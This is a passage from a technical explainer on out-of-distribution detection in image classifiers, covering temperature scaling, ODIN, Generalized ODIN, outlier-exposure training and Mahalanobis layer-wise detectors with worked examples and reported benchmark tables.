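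Calibration is also an odd goal for OOD inputs. Every label the classifier can give an unfamiliar object is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero, but the MSP is never below $1/K$.

With two classes, temperature scaling has no effect on detection at all. If $d$ is the gap between the two logits,

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

which increases with $d$ at every temperature. Gaps of 2 and 4 give confidences of 88 and 98 percent at $T=1$, and 73 and 88 percent at $T=2$. The operator would have to move the threshold, but the same images would raise the alarm. The AUROC and the miss rate at any given false-alarm rate stay exactly the same, however much the calibration improves.

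### What temperature does with more than two classes

With three or more classes, the temperature can change the ranking. Let $z_m$ be the largest logit and $\bar z$ the average of all $K$ logits. The MSP at temperature $T$ is

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_m - z_j)/T}}$$

When $T$ is large, every exponent is small and $e^{-u}$ is close to $1-u$. The sum is then about $K - K(z_m-\bar z)/T$, which gives

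$$\text{MSP}_T \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_m - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

At high temperatures, the MSP ranks images by how far the top logit is above the average logit. At low temperatures, it depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and those closest to it, because the exponential shrinks the contribution of much smaller logits to almost nothing.

Take the earlier inputs A, with logits (10, 8, 0), and B, with logits (4, 0, 0). Their top logits exceed the average by 4 and 2.67:

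| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 96.5% | A |
| 2 | 72.7% | 78.7% | A |
| 10 | 45.7% | 42.7% | B |
| 1,000 | 33.47% | 33.42% | B |

The order of A and B flips at a temperature of about 3.3. If A is the normal input and B the unfamiliar one, temperatures above that rank them correctly.

This high-temperature ranking is the same as that of LogitGap, a 2025 score that subtracts the average of the other logits from the top one, because the two scores differ only by the constant factor $(K-1)/K$. Liang and colleagues derived this quantity in 2017 to explain why ODIN uses a high temperature.

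They also looked at the next term in the approximation, which involves the squares of the gaps. A CIFAR-10 network's logits for a picture of a dog are typically high for "dog", nearly as high for "cat" and low for "truck", whereas for an OOD image, the logits below the highest tend to be more alike. For a given average gap, unevenness among these lower logits reduces the MSP, because a class with a small gap gains more probability than the classes with large gaps lose. This lowers normal images' scores at low temperatures, but the effect is negligible when $T$ is large. Increasing $T$ beyond about 100 made little difference.

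In networks with many classes, the average logit may vary little between images, in which case the high-temperature MSP ranks images almost exactly as the maximum logit does. This may explain why ODIN and the maximum logit had the same average AUROC on a vision transformer in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), 93.73 percent, while the plain MSP had 88.89 percent. The match also suggests that ODIN's other component, a small change to the image, did not help there.

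None of this makes the probabilities more accurate. At $T=1{,}000$, a ten-class network gives every image a confidence of about 10 percent. Liang and colleagues' DenseNet correctly classifies 95 percent of CIFAR-10's test images, so its ECE at that temperature would be about 85 percent.

### ODIN

ODIN combines a high temperature with a small perturbation of the input. It handles each image $x$ in five steps:

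1. The image goes through the network, which gives the logits and the predicted class $\hat y$. ODIN computes the probability $S(x;T)$ of that class at temperature $T$.
2. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, finds how $\log S(x;T)$ would respond to a small change in each pixel value.
3. ODIN shifts every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the confidence:

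$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

4. The changed image goes through the network again, and ODIN computes the MSP at temperature $T$.
5. If this score is at or below the threshold, ODIN raises an alarm. Otherwise the system accepts the image and keeps the label for the original version.

The perturbation in step 3 comes from research on adversarial examples, where it lowers the score of the correct class to cause a mistake. ODIN instead uses it to raise the score of the predicted class, so it doesn't need the correct label. This requires one additional forward pass and one backward pass per image.

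Raising the confidence of every image helps only if normal images gain more than OOD ones. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \rVert_1$$

so the gain is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, taken over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image. If that sum is 50 for a normal image and 20 for an OOD image, a perturbation of 0.0014 multiplies their confidences by about 1.07 and 1.03. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images did tend to have larger gradients than most OOD images, even among images with the same softmax score. This is an observation about particular networks, and nothing guarantees it for others. Too large an $\varepsilon$ also hurts detection, probably because the approximation breaks down.

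ODIN's best-known result comes from a 100-layer DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet images as OOD inputs. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, ODIN reduced the miss rate at 5 percent false alarms from 34.7 percent for the plain MSP to 4.3 percent, and raised the AUROC from 95.3 to 99.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this $\varepsilon$ shifts each value by about a third of one step on a 256-level scale.

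Other combinations of networks and data gave very different gains:

| Network and ID data | OOD data | Missed at 5% false alarms, MSP → ODIN | $T$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% → 4.3% | 1,000 | 0.0014 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 39.3% → 8.7% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% → 23.4% | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
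| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% → 44.3% | 1,000 | 0.0022 |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% → 81.1% | 1 | 0.0002 |

The LSUN row shows the effect of temperature alone, because the best perturbation there was zero. Ranking images by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit cut the misses by more than three quarters.

The last row is a near-OOD test using unseen classes from the same dataset, and ODIN barely helped there. The best temperature was 1 and the best perturbation was tiny, so tuning effectively disabled both components. Liang and colleagues expected this test to be extremely hard because the two groups of images are so similar.

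Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and perturbation size separately for each OOD dataset. They held out 1,000 of its images, tried ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes on them, and tested the best combination on the rest. An operator who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive has no such images to tune on.

### Generalized ODIN

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues) removes the need for OOD data by building an input-dependent temperature into the classifier and choosing the perturbation size using only normal images.

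Their starting point is that an ordinary classifier assumes that its input is in-distribution. Writing $d_{\text{in}}$ for that assumption, its output is a conditional probability:

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

For a strange image, the probability of being in-distribution might be 0.10, and the probability of being both in-distribution and a dog might be 0.09. The classifier's output for "dog" is the second divided by the first, or 90 percent, which doesn't show that both probabilities are small.

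Hsu and colleagues give the network the same structure by computing each logit as a quotient,

$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

where $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its penultimate features. Each class has its own $h_i(x)$, computed in one of three ways: as an ordinary weighted sum of the features, as a negative squared distance to a learned point, or as a cosine similarity. Training uses the standard loss and no OOD images. At test time, the largest $h_i(x)$ serves as the detection score, although $g(x)$ can also be used.

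Suppose a normal two-class input has $h = (6, 1)$ and $g = 0.9$, while an OOD input has $h = (1.2, 0.2)$ and $g = 0.18$. Both have logits of 6.67 and 1.11, so their softmax probabilities are identical, but the largest $h_i$ is 6 for the normal input and 1.2 for the OOD input.

The hope is that on inputs where $h$ is hard to raise, the network reduces the loss by lowering $g$ instead. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure encourages this split but does not guarantee it. In many of their experiments, $g(x)$ alone detected OOD inputs significantly better than the baselines, so it seems to capture more than a scaling factor. The method requires training a new network, so unlike ODIN it is not post-hoc.

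Hsu and colleagues try six perturbation sizes from 0.0025 to 0.08 and keep the one that gives normal validation images the highest total score. This relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that perturbation raises the scores of normal images more than those of OOD images. The procedure uses no OOD images, so it cannot test whether this holds, and a perturbation could raise both groups' scores equally. Hsu and colleagues still report that their two changes together improved significantly on ODIN and came close to, or sometimes beat, a leading detector that used OOD images for tuning.

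### Training on outliers

A more direct approach is to train the network to be unsure about inputs outside its classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

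The first term rewards correct labels on normal images. In the second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's output is from $U$, the distribution that gives every class the same probability. The divergence is zero when all ten classes get 10 percent, and 1.85 when one class gets 91 percent and the others get 1 percent each. $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. Despite the paper's title, this "confidence loss" does not target calibration in the sense of the ECE, which concerns only normal images.

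The loss needs examples of OOD images, and the choice matters enormously. Lee and colleagues trained one network on SVHN's digits with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and another the other way round:

| Classifier (outliers in training) | OOD test data | Missed at 5% false alarms, usual loss → confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-10 | 52.6% → 0.1% |
| SVHN (CIFAR-10) | TinyImageNet | 51.0% → 0.0% |
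| SVHN (CIFAR-10) | LSUN | 53.7% → 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (SVHN) | SVHN | 86.3% → 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (SVHN) | TinyImageNet | 86.4% → 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (SVHN) | LSUN | 86.0% → 89.5% |

After training on varied photographs, the digit classifier learned to reject other photographs too. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers taught it to reject house numbers, but made it slightly worse on everything else except random noise. A plausible reason is that a network can learn to recognize house numbers as if they were an eleventh class without learning the boundaries of the other ten.

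The baseline was also unusually weak. With the usual loss, the CIFAR-10 network classified only 80 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its AUROCs against the three image datasets in the table were 40 to 47 percent, worse than chance. Liang and colleagues' DenseNet missed far fewer TinyImageNet images with the plain MSP.

It is hard to know in advance which outliers to train on, so Lee and colleagues proposed generating them. In a two-dimensional toy problem, training with 100 outliers scattered over a large square left the classifier overconfident near the known classes, while training with 100 from a smaller square around those classes made it unsure everywhere outside them. They concluded that outliers just outside the known data are the most useful.

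A generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce such outliers for images. It consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Lee and colleagues add the KL term to the generator's loss, so that it learns to make images that look like the training data but get low-confidence predictions from the classifier. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier, which learns to give these images low confidence. With a 13-layer VGG network, this reduced the share of LSUN images missed from 53.7 to 1.1 percent for SVHN and from 86.0 to 60.9 percent for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is still poor, but much better than the 89.5 percent obtained with real SVHN images as outliers.

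Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, goes back to real images but uses a large and varied collection of them. For a softmax classifier, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k\mid x)\Big]$$

The second term equals Lee and colleagues' KL divergence plus the constant $\log K$, so with $\lambda = \beta$ the two losses have the same gradient. The methods differ in where the outliers come from. Outlier exposure avoids training a GAN, but it needs outliers that are varied enough to represent those that arrive later and that don't show the known classes.

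When such outliers are available, training on them can improve detection greatly, as Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned energy detector showed. Outliers that are too easy, such as Hein and colleagues' noise images, help little on near-OOD tests. Hsu and colleagues object more generally that the space of possible images is too large for any collection to cover, so the choice of outliers biases what the network learns to reject.

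### Does better calibration bring better detection?

Recent experiments give little evidence that improving calibration on normal data reliably improves OOD detection. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, tested the two goals separately on a wide residual network, with CIFAR-100 as normal data and TinyImageNet as OOD data. One training penalty targeted calibration error on normal images, and another, closely related to outlier exposure, targeted confidence on unlabelled outliers.

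The calibration penalty reduced the ECE by more than 20 percent for an ordinary network and by 50 percent for a Bayesian one, which averages predictions over many plausible settings of its weights, but it did not improve detection for either. The penalty on outliers greatly improved detection for both, although this is close to a best case because the training outliers came from the same distribution as the OOD test images.

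Huang also found that, at a given level of OOD detection, adding the calibration penalty to the Bayesian network lowered its accuracy on normal images. To do well on accuracy, calibration and detection together, Huang added a selector that withholds answers where it predicts poor calibration. The combination beat the version without the calibration penalty on all three only when the selector rejected more than half of the normal images, which is far too many for a system with a strict false-alarm limit.

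Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, report a more mixed picture. They compared several calibration methods on a ResNet-50 and measured how well each detected SVHN images with CIFAR-10 as normal data. The ECE figures below come from CIFAR-100, so they are only a rough guide to each method's calibration on CIFAR-10:

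| Method | ECE on CIFAR-100 | SVHN missed at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.0% | 30.5% | 95.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 8.0% | 22.2% | 97.0% |
| Label smoothing | 11.0% | 29.3% | 92.6% |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 4.8% | 25.0% | 96.4% |
| MMCE | 8.7% | 12.1% | 98.3% |

Label smoothing trains the network towards targets slightly below 100 percent. The margin-based version applies only when the gaps between logits get too large. MMCE adds a training penalty for mismatches between confidence and correctness.

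All four methods reduced the misses on SVHN, but a lower ECE did not reliably mean fewer misses. MMCE missed by far the fewest images, though its ECE was worse than that of standard training. Margin-based label smoothing had the best ECE but reduced misses only modestly. Ordinary label smoothing missed slightly fewer OOD images than standard training at 5 percent false alarms, but its AUROC was clearly lower, so it must have done worse at some other false-alarm rates.

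The gain from temperature scaling fits the analysis above. Temperature scaling doesn't change the weights, so with ten classes it can affect detection only by changing how images rank. It raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 here, contrary to what Guo and colleagues found, which also suggests that its effect on detection doesn't depend on better calibration.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that calibration should go together with refinement, the separation between the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions. Refinement concerns ranking, so it is closer to what a detector needs. Their method first trains the network to group images of the same class together, then fits the final layer with a calibration loss. This reduced the misses of standard training from 30.5 to 16.3 percent, but adding it to MMCE raised the misses from 12.1 to 20.8 percent.

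LogitNorm is the clearest case of a method that improves OOD detection but worsens calibration. During training, it rescales the logit vector to a fixed length so that the network can't reduce its loss just by making the logits larger. On CIFAR-100, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured an ECE of 67.8 percent for LogitNorm, more than ten times that of standard training. Yet *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that LogitNorm improved OOD detection on both CIFAR datasets.

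The same paper proposes a modified version, ELogitNorm, which reduced FPR95, as the paper defines it, from 51.5 to 27.7 percent on ImageNet's far-OOD data, a larger improvement than LogitNorm's. The benefit again depended on the kind of OOD input. On near-OOD data, ELogitNorm's results stayed stable, while LogitNorm sometimes made detection worse.

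## Gaussian models of the network's layers

Gaussian detectors use the network's internal activations instead of its output. They record where normal images fall in activation space and flag images that fall elsewhere.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known detector of this kind. The detector models each class as a Gaussian distribution, measures how far a new image is from the nearest class, and combines these distances from several layers. It is post-hoc, whereas the same four researchers had proposed training on generated outliers a year earlier.

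### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class given the input, without modelling the inputs. A generative classifier models what the inputs of each class look like, then uses Bayes' rule to get the class probabilities. Under certain assumptions, the two kinds of classifier have the same form.

Let $f$ be the vector of an image's penultimate features. Suppose class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of all images, and its features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. It has no subscript because all $K$ classes share it. The density of class $c$ is then

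$$p(f \mid y=c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^{d}\,|\Sigma|}}\; e^{-D_c(f)/2}, \qquad D_c(f) = (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $D_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $f$ to the class mean. The fraction in front is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

$$P(y=c \mid f) = \frac{\pi_c\, e^{-D_c(f)/2}}{\sum_k \pi_k\, e^{-D_k(f)/2}}$$

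Multiplying out the distance gives three terms:

$$D_c(f) = f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f \;-\; 2\,\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

The first term does not depend on the class, so it cancels too. What remains is

$$P(y=c \mid f) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top f + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top f + b_k}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

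This is a softmax over logits that are weighted sums of the features plus a constant, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. This form requires all classes to share a covariance matrix. If each class had its own matrix $\Sigma_c$, the term $f^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} f$ would differ between classes and would not cancel, so the logits would be quadratic in the features.

The cancellation also suggests why a softmax can be a poor detector. The Gaussian model keeps the distances $D_c$, which are all large when an image is far from every class, but the softmax's class probabilities depend only on the differences between these distances.

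### Why the converse fails

Lee and colleagues reason from this result that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance. The derivation does not show that they do, because other distributions lead to the same softmax. Take any positive function $g(f)$ and let every class have a density proportional to

$$g(f)\, e^{w_c^\top f}$$

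provided that the total is finite. Bayes' rule cancels $g$, whatever it is, and the class probabilities are again a softmax over linear logits. The Gaussian case is just one choice of $g$.

The machine-learning lecture notes from Stanford (2021) give a counterexample with two Poisson distributions. Suppose a single feature is a count that averages 2 in one class and 6 in the other, and the classes are equally common. For a count of $n$, the log-odds in favour of the second class are $n \log 3 - 4$. This is linear in $n$, so the probability of the second class is exactly a softmax, 33 percent for a count of 3 and 60 percent for a count of 4. But counts are whole numbers that can't go below zero, so they are not Gaussian, and their variance differs between the classes, at 2 in the first and 6 in the second.

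Lee and colleagues offer some experimental support for the Gaussian model. They gave each test image from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN the label of the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance, and this was about as accurate as the softmax. A two-dimensional plot of the CIFAR-10 features also showed ten clearly separate clusters. These results are good evidence that the class means are well separated, but only weak evidence that the classes are Gaussian. The label depends only on which mean is nearest, so clusters with long tails or different shapes could give the same accuracy. Detection depends much more on the tails, because the in-distribution images furthest from their class means cause the false alarms.

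The assumption that all classes share a covariance matrix is particularly open to doubt. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, point out that a softmax layer compares features with its weights mainly by direction. The features of each class therefore tend to stretch outward from the origin along the class's own direction, and clusters that stretch in different directions can't have the same covariance matrix.

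*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested both assumptions on networks trained for ImageNet. In two transformers, a SwinV2 and a DeiT3, the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The variances of individual classes also differed considerably from the shared variance, with deviation scores of 0.26 and 0.24, where zero means perfect agreement. A third transformer, a ViT trained with a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularization, scored 0.05, and its features looked roughly Gaussian. The assumptions may therefore be reasonable for one network and badly wrong for another that classifies equally well.

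### The Mahalanobis score

To build the detector, an engineer runs the training images through the network and computes each class mean and the shared covariance:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The covariance measures how images scatter around their own class mean, pooled over all classes. The confidence score of a new image is then

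$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

or minus the squared distance to the nearest class. It is zero for an image exactly at a class mean and falls as the image moves away, so a low score raises the alarm. If the Gaussian model is right, $M(x)$ is twice the log density of the nearest class, apart from a constant.

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes has a practical benefit even if the classes' true covariances differ. Lee and colleagues' ResNet has 512 penultimate features, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and a 512-feature covariance matrix computed from 500 images has no inverse. Pooling all 50,000 training images avoids this problem. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) tried separate covariances in a related layer-wise detector and found that it performed much worse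 on CIFAR-100, which the paper attributes to the small number of images per class.

Here is a small example with two features and two equally common classes:

$$\mu_1 = (0,0), \qquad \mu_2 = (6,0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first feature has a standard deviation of 2 within each class and the second has one of 0.5. Inverting the matrix turns the variances into divisors, so for a point that differs from a mean by $a$ in the first feature and $b$ in the second,

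$$D = \frac{a^2}{4} + \frac{b^2}{0.25}$$

The point $(3,2)$ is equally far from both means. Its squared Euclidean distance is $9 + 4 = 13$, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is $2.25 + 16 = 18.25$. The point $(-4,0)$ is nearest to the first mean, with a squared Euclidean distance of 16 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4. The table adds two more points and the softmax confidence that follows from the same Gaussian model:

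| Point | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 98.9% |
| $(-4,0)$ | 16 | 4 | 99.997% |
| $(3,2)$ | 13 | 18.25 | 50% |
| $(0,2)$ | 4 | 16 | 98.9% |

Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance rank $(3,2)$ and $(-4,0)$ in opposite order. By Euclidean distance, $(-4,0)$ is farther from its class mean, but it is only two standard deviations away, along a feature that varies a lot. The point $(3,2)$ is four standard deviations away along the feature that hardly varies. If the classes were Gaussian, about 13.5 percent of a class's own images would have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 4, the value for $(-4,0)$, and only about one in 9,000 would have one above 18.25, the value for $(3,2)$.

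The softmax confidence is the same at $(0,2)$ as at the class mean, because the second feature has the same mean in both classes and so doesn't affect the class probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance, however, is larger at $(0,2)$ than at the class mean.

### Directions that the classifier hardly uses

Kamoi and Kobayashi found something similar in a real network. For any covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over its principal directions, the uncorrelated directions in which the features vary:

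$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the image's displacement from the mean along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of normal images in that direction. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ means that a small displacement counts heavily wherever normal images hardly vary.

They split the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. A simple classifier using only the top nine was right on 94.1 percent of images, as good as one using all 512, while a classifier using only the rest managed 20.5 percent. For detecting SVHN digits, the order was reversed:

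| Distance used | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, top 9 directions | 88.1% |
| Mahalanobis, other 503 directions | 94.1% |
| Euclidean | 89.3% |
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian for all classes together | 93.9% |

A score that used only the directions nearly useless for classification did as well as the full score, and so did a single Gaussian that ignored the classes. On this pair of datasets, the score seems to work because the features of house-number images differ from those of CIFAR-10 images in directions where the CIFAR-10 features barely vary. The link between Gaussian classes and the softmax was the reason for trying the score, but it can't explain why the score worked here.

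If so, the Mahalanobis score and a softmax score should each catch some images that the other misses. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the full layer-wise detector with ODIN, and this usually improved detection. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 98.3 to 99.4 percent.

### The full detector

The complete detector uses features from the end of every main block of the network, not just from the penultimate layer. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which later layers may discard if they don't help separate the known classes. In Lee and colleagues' DenseNet, scores from early layers often separated TinyImageNet and LSUN images from CIFAR-10 better than scores from the final features.

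The engineer first prepares the detector:

1. Average-pool each chosen layer. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels, and pooling replaces each grid with its average. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values shrinks from 65,536 numbers to 64, and its covariance matrix from more than two billion distinct entries to 2,080. The position of a pattern in the image is lost.
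2. Fit the Gaussians. Each layer $\ell$ gets its own class means $\hat\mu_{\ell,c}$ and its own shared covariance $\hat\Sigma_\ell$, computed from the training images.
3. Use validation images to choose the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$.

When a new image $x$ arrives, the detector repeats the first three of these steps for each layer and then combines the results:

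1. It finds the class $\hat c$ whose mean is nearest in that layer. This need not be the class that the network predicts.
2. It shifts every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, up or down, so as to bring the image closer to that mean:

$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D_{\ell,\hat c}(x)\big)$$

3. It runs the shifted image through the network and computes the layer's score $M_\ell$, again using the nearest class.
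4. It adds up the weighted scores, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$, and compares the total with the threshold.

The perturbation resembles ODIN's, but it reduces a distance instead of raising a softmax probability. Like ODIN's, it helps because normal images typically respond more strongly than OOD ones. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) describes this difference as an empirical finding. Each layer needs its own perturbation, so a detector that uses five layers needs five backward passes and five extra forward passes per image, although some of these passes cover only part of the network.

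Logistic regression sets the weights. It takes the layer scores of validation images labelled as normal or OOD and fits

$$P(\text{normal}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x))}}$$

A layer whose scores don't help separate the two groups should get a weight close to zero. The weights also put the layers on a common scale. Under the Gaussian model, the average squared distance equals the number of features, so squared distances are around 512 for a layer with 512 channels and around 64 for one with 64. In an unweighted sum, random variation in the wide layer could obscure a clear signal from the narrow one.

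The requirements of the steps differ a good deal:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Average pooling | Access to the network's intermediate activations |
| Class means and covariances | Labelled training images |
| Perturbation | Gradients with respect to the pixels, and validation data to choose $\varepsilon$ |
| Layer scores | The stored means and inverse covariance of each layer |
| Layer weights | Validation images of two kinds, normal and OOD, or a substitute for the OOD ones |
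| Threshold | Held-out normal images |

The detector cannot be used on a classifier that runs behind someone else's online service, because it needs access to the network's layers. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) call such detectors "white-box" in *IGEOOD*, in contrast to methods like MSP that need only the classifier's output. Their own layer-wise detector also uses Gaussians but ignores the covariances between features, so a layer with 512 features needs only 512 variances. It combines these layers with the logits and uses a different distance measure.

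### Where the layer weights come from

Fitting the Gaussians requires no OOD images, but fitting the layer weights does. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they later tested on. They used the same images to choose the perturbation size from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. They ran the final test on different images from the OOD dataset, but the layer weights were already tuned to detect that kind of image.

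Lee and colleagues acknowledge that OOD images for fitting the layer weights may not be available in practice. They instead fitted the weights on adversarial examples made from normal images, although this lowered detection in many cases. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) also fits its layer weights on a substitute for OOD data, in this case slightly perturbed images. How well the weights work then depends on how well the altered images represent the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

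The best layer weights vary with the type of OOD input. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish two conditions in chest X-rays, then pasted grey squares or white rings onto test scans. Squares and rings were easiest to detect at different depths of the network, and the best weights for one worsened detection of the other. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found the same with existing benchmarks. Their fitted weights favoured early layers on one medical benchmark, middle layers on another and late layers on ImageNet. The weights also differed between two near-OOD datasets on ImageNet.

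Several methods need no OOD data. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses a single layer, on the ground that the layer weights can't be chosen properly when the OOD data are unknown. According to Müller and Hein, most researchers have since switched to using only features from the penultimate layer. Another method is to standardize each layer's score, using its mean and standard deviation on the training images, and then add the scores. Anthony and Kamnitsas do this within each of four sections of the network, which gives four detectors, each with its own threshold.

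*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* converts each layer's distance into a p-value, the share of normal images with a distance at least as large. It then combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

$$F = -2\sum_\ell \log p_\ell$$

With p-values of 0.04 and 0.03 from two layers, $F$ is 13.5. If the layers were independent, only 0.9 percent of normal images would reach that value, so two mildly unusual scores together are fairly strong evidence that an image is out-of-distribution. Layers of the same network are not independent, so the threshold for $F$ should come from normal images rather than the textbook formula. The paper reports better results than with the original detector, without perturbing the image.

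### What each component added in 2018

Lee and colleagues tested the components separately on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data:

| Detector | SVHN detected at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with all layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
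| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain Gaussian score detected many more digits than MSP, but its detection rate was 32 percentage points lower than ODIN's. Its AUROC was within three points of ODIN's.

ODIN used a perturbation and settings chosen on SVHN images, while the plain Gaussian score used neither. With its own perturbation, the Gaussian score overtook ODIN, missing 7.7 percent of the digits compared with ODIN's 13.4 percent. This is the fairest comparison in the table because both detectors then use one score, one perturbation and the same kind of validation data. The Gaussian score's lead over ODIN is much smaller than its lead over MSP.

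Perturbation and the use of all layers each removed more than four fifths of the plain score's misses. Combining them did only a little better than either alone, which suggests that they mostly correct the same misses. Both also depend on validation data, which here included SVHN images. Of the detectors in the table, only MSP and the plain Gaussian score used no SVHN images, and they missed 67.5 and 45.5 percent of the digits, respectively.

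The full detector beat ODIN in all 18 combinations of network, normal data and OOD data that Lee and colleagues tried with this kind of tuning, but its lead varied widely. For a DenseNet with LSUN images as the OOD data, the detection rate rose from ODIN's 96.2 percent to 97.2 percent with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and from 41.2 to 91.4 percent with CIFAR-100. None of the 18 was a near-OOD test such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the detector also performed better than MSP and ODIN when the network had few training images or when some of their labels were random.

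Lee and colleagues also used the same detector to spot adversarial examples. For one strong attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it reached an AUROC of 95.8 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for the best earlier method. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that small deliberate changes to an input can defeat OOD detectors, including this one.

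## Where the Gaussian score fails and how it has been repaired

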